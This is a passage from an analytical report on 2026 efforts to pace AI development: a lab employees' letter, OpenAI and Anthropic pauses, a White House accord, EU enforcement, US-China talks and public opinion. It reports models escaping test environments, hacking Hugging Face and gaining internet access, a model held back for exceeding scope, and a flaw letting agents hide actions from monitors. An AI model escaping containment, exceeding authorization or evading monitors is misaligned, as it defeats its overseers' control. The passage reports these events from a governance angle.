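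This is the clearest case in 2026 of the anticipation Jedlička describes, because the signatories were reacting to self-improvement they expected but had not yet seen in full, and they had some power over it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the number of signatures later passed 1,200.

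The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks this wording let people sign without agreeing on when to intervene or how great the danger is. The signatories' comments, reported by The Decoder, show how little they agreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

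Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment. The letter brought the subject into public discussion but did not by itself change the speed of any research.

### Pauses at the laboratories

That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It then stopped some of its work twice.

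| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 20 September | Began a pause in training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access |
| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Late September | Said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
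| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 1 October | Resumed training of its most capable models, without internet access |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause involved substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but by late September it had found another reason to stop.

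OpenAI's September pause in advanced AI training lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. The company said it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training. Customers probably noticed little, since OpenAI's list of releases includes two launches during those 11 days.

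OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had planned to release that model in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned date. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The delay was therefore short, and the model released after it was better suited to the loop that the employees had worried about.

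In the growth equation, a complete pause sets k to zero for a time and then restores it. Progress resumes at its old rate after the delay, and p doesn't change. Even this overstates the effect, since some work continued throughout.

The new controls may last longer than the pauses did. OpenAI now monitors far more of its models' tool use, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for that work. A laboratory that monitored everything would get about 17 per cent less work from the same chips. But if its computing power grew four- to fivefold a year, as training computation has, it would make up that loss in six or seven weeks. Safety measures of this size redirect resources but don't slow the long-run trend much.

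Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's controls. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

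Anthropic also said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Both companies were reacting largely to accidents that had already happened, so the pauses fit Jedlička's idea less well than the letter does. The pauses also show how far a company can slow down voluntarily and how soon it has reasons to resume. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's acceleration, and Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

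### Accords, laws and talks

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent committee of the board review the results.

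President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. The accord may improve the supervision of AI, but it does not limit how fast a company trains its next model.

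The government could still add legal pressure. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law, and a presidential task force must report by about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). In one such incident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. But Clayton said the government was "not holding people back" from new developments.

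The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers don't depend on a company's goodwill, so they should last longer than a voluntary pause. But they mostly concern how companies test, document and secure their models, and they don't limit the pace of research. The EU can also delay its own rules. It postponed those for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

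A worldwide slowdown would also need China's cooperation. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave November as the deadline for the next meeting. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit both sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not to any limit.

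Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. In 2024 the two governments made a narrower written promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A direct line could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but so far the talks have not slowed either country's research. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

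Some politicians want much stronger restrictions. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of machines a thousand times more intelligent than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A law that did this would be a social singularity by almost any definition.

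### Public opinion and data centres

Laws of that kind would need public support, and surveys suggest some exists. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

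A larger study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 per cent used them regularly. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent, while use spread rapidly. Distrust has evidently not kept most people from using AI, though some might use it more if they trusted it.

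Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of national law. In Pew's survey, 50 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned, one of the highest figures, yet the United States relies on a voluntary accord. South Korea had the lowest figure, 16 per cent, but its parliament had already passed a broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed attitudes. Still, neither survey shows that attitudes caused a change in policy.

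Public opinion has had a more visible effect on data centres, because local residents can often influence planning decisions. The American projects cancelled early in 2026 are an example. Residents usually object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so they can hinder AI development without having any view about superintelligence. Such opposition might continue even if fears of an intelligence explosion faded.

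Singapore and Ireland restricted new data centres earlier and have since eased those limits. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, and developers built many across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. After 2022, Singapore began approving a few again under stricter efficiency rules. In Ireland, the grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. The sector's share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, as centres that already had connections used more power. At the end of 2025, the Irish regulator decided to allow new centres that provide their own generation or storage.

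These limits changed where companies built and what they had to pay for. They would slow AI as a whole only if enough places refused at about the same time to leave companies with nowhere else to build. Even then, laboratories could keep improving their software on the chips they already had.
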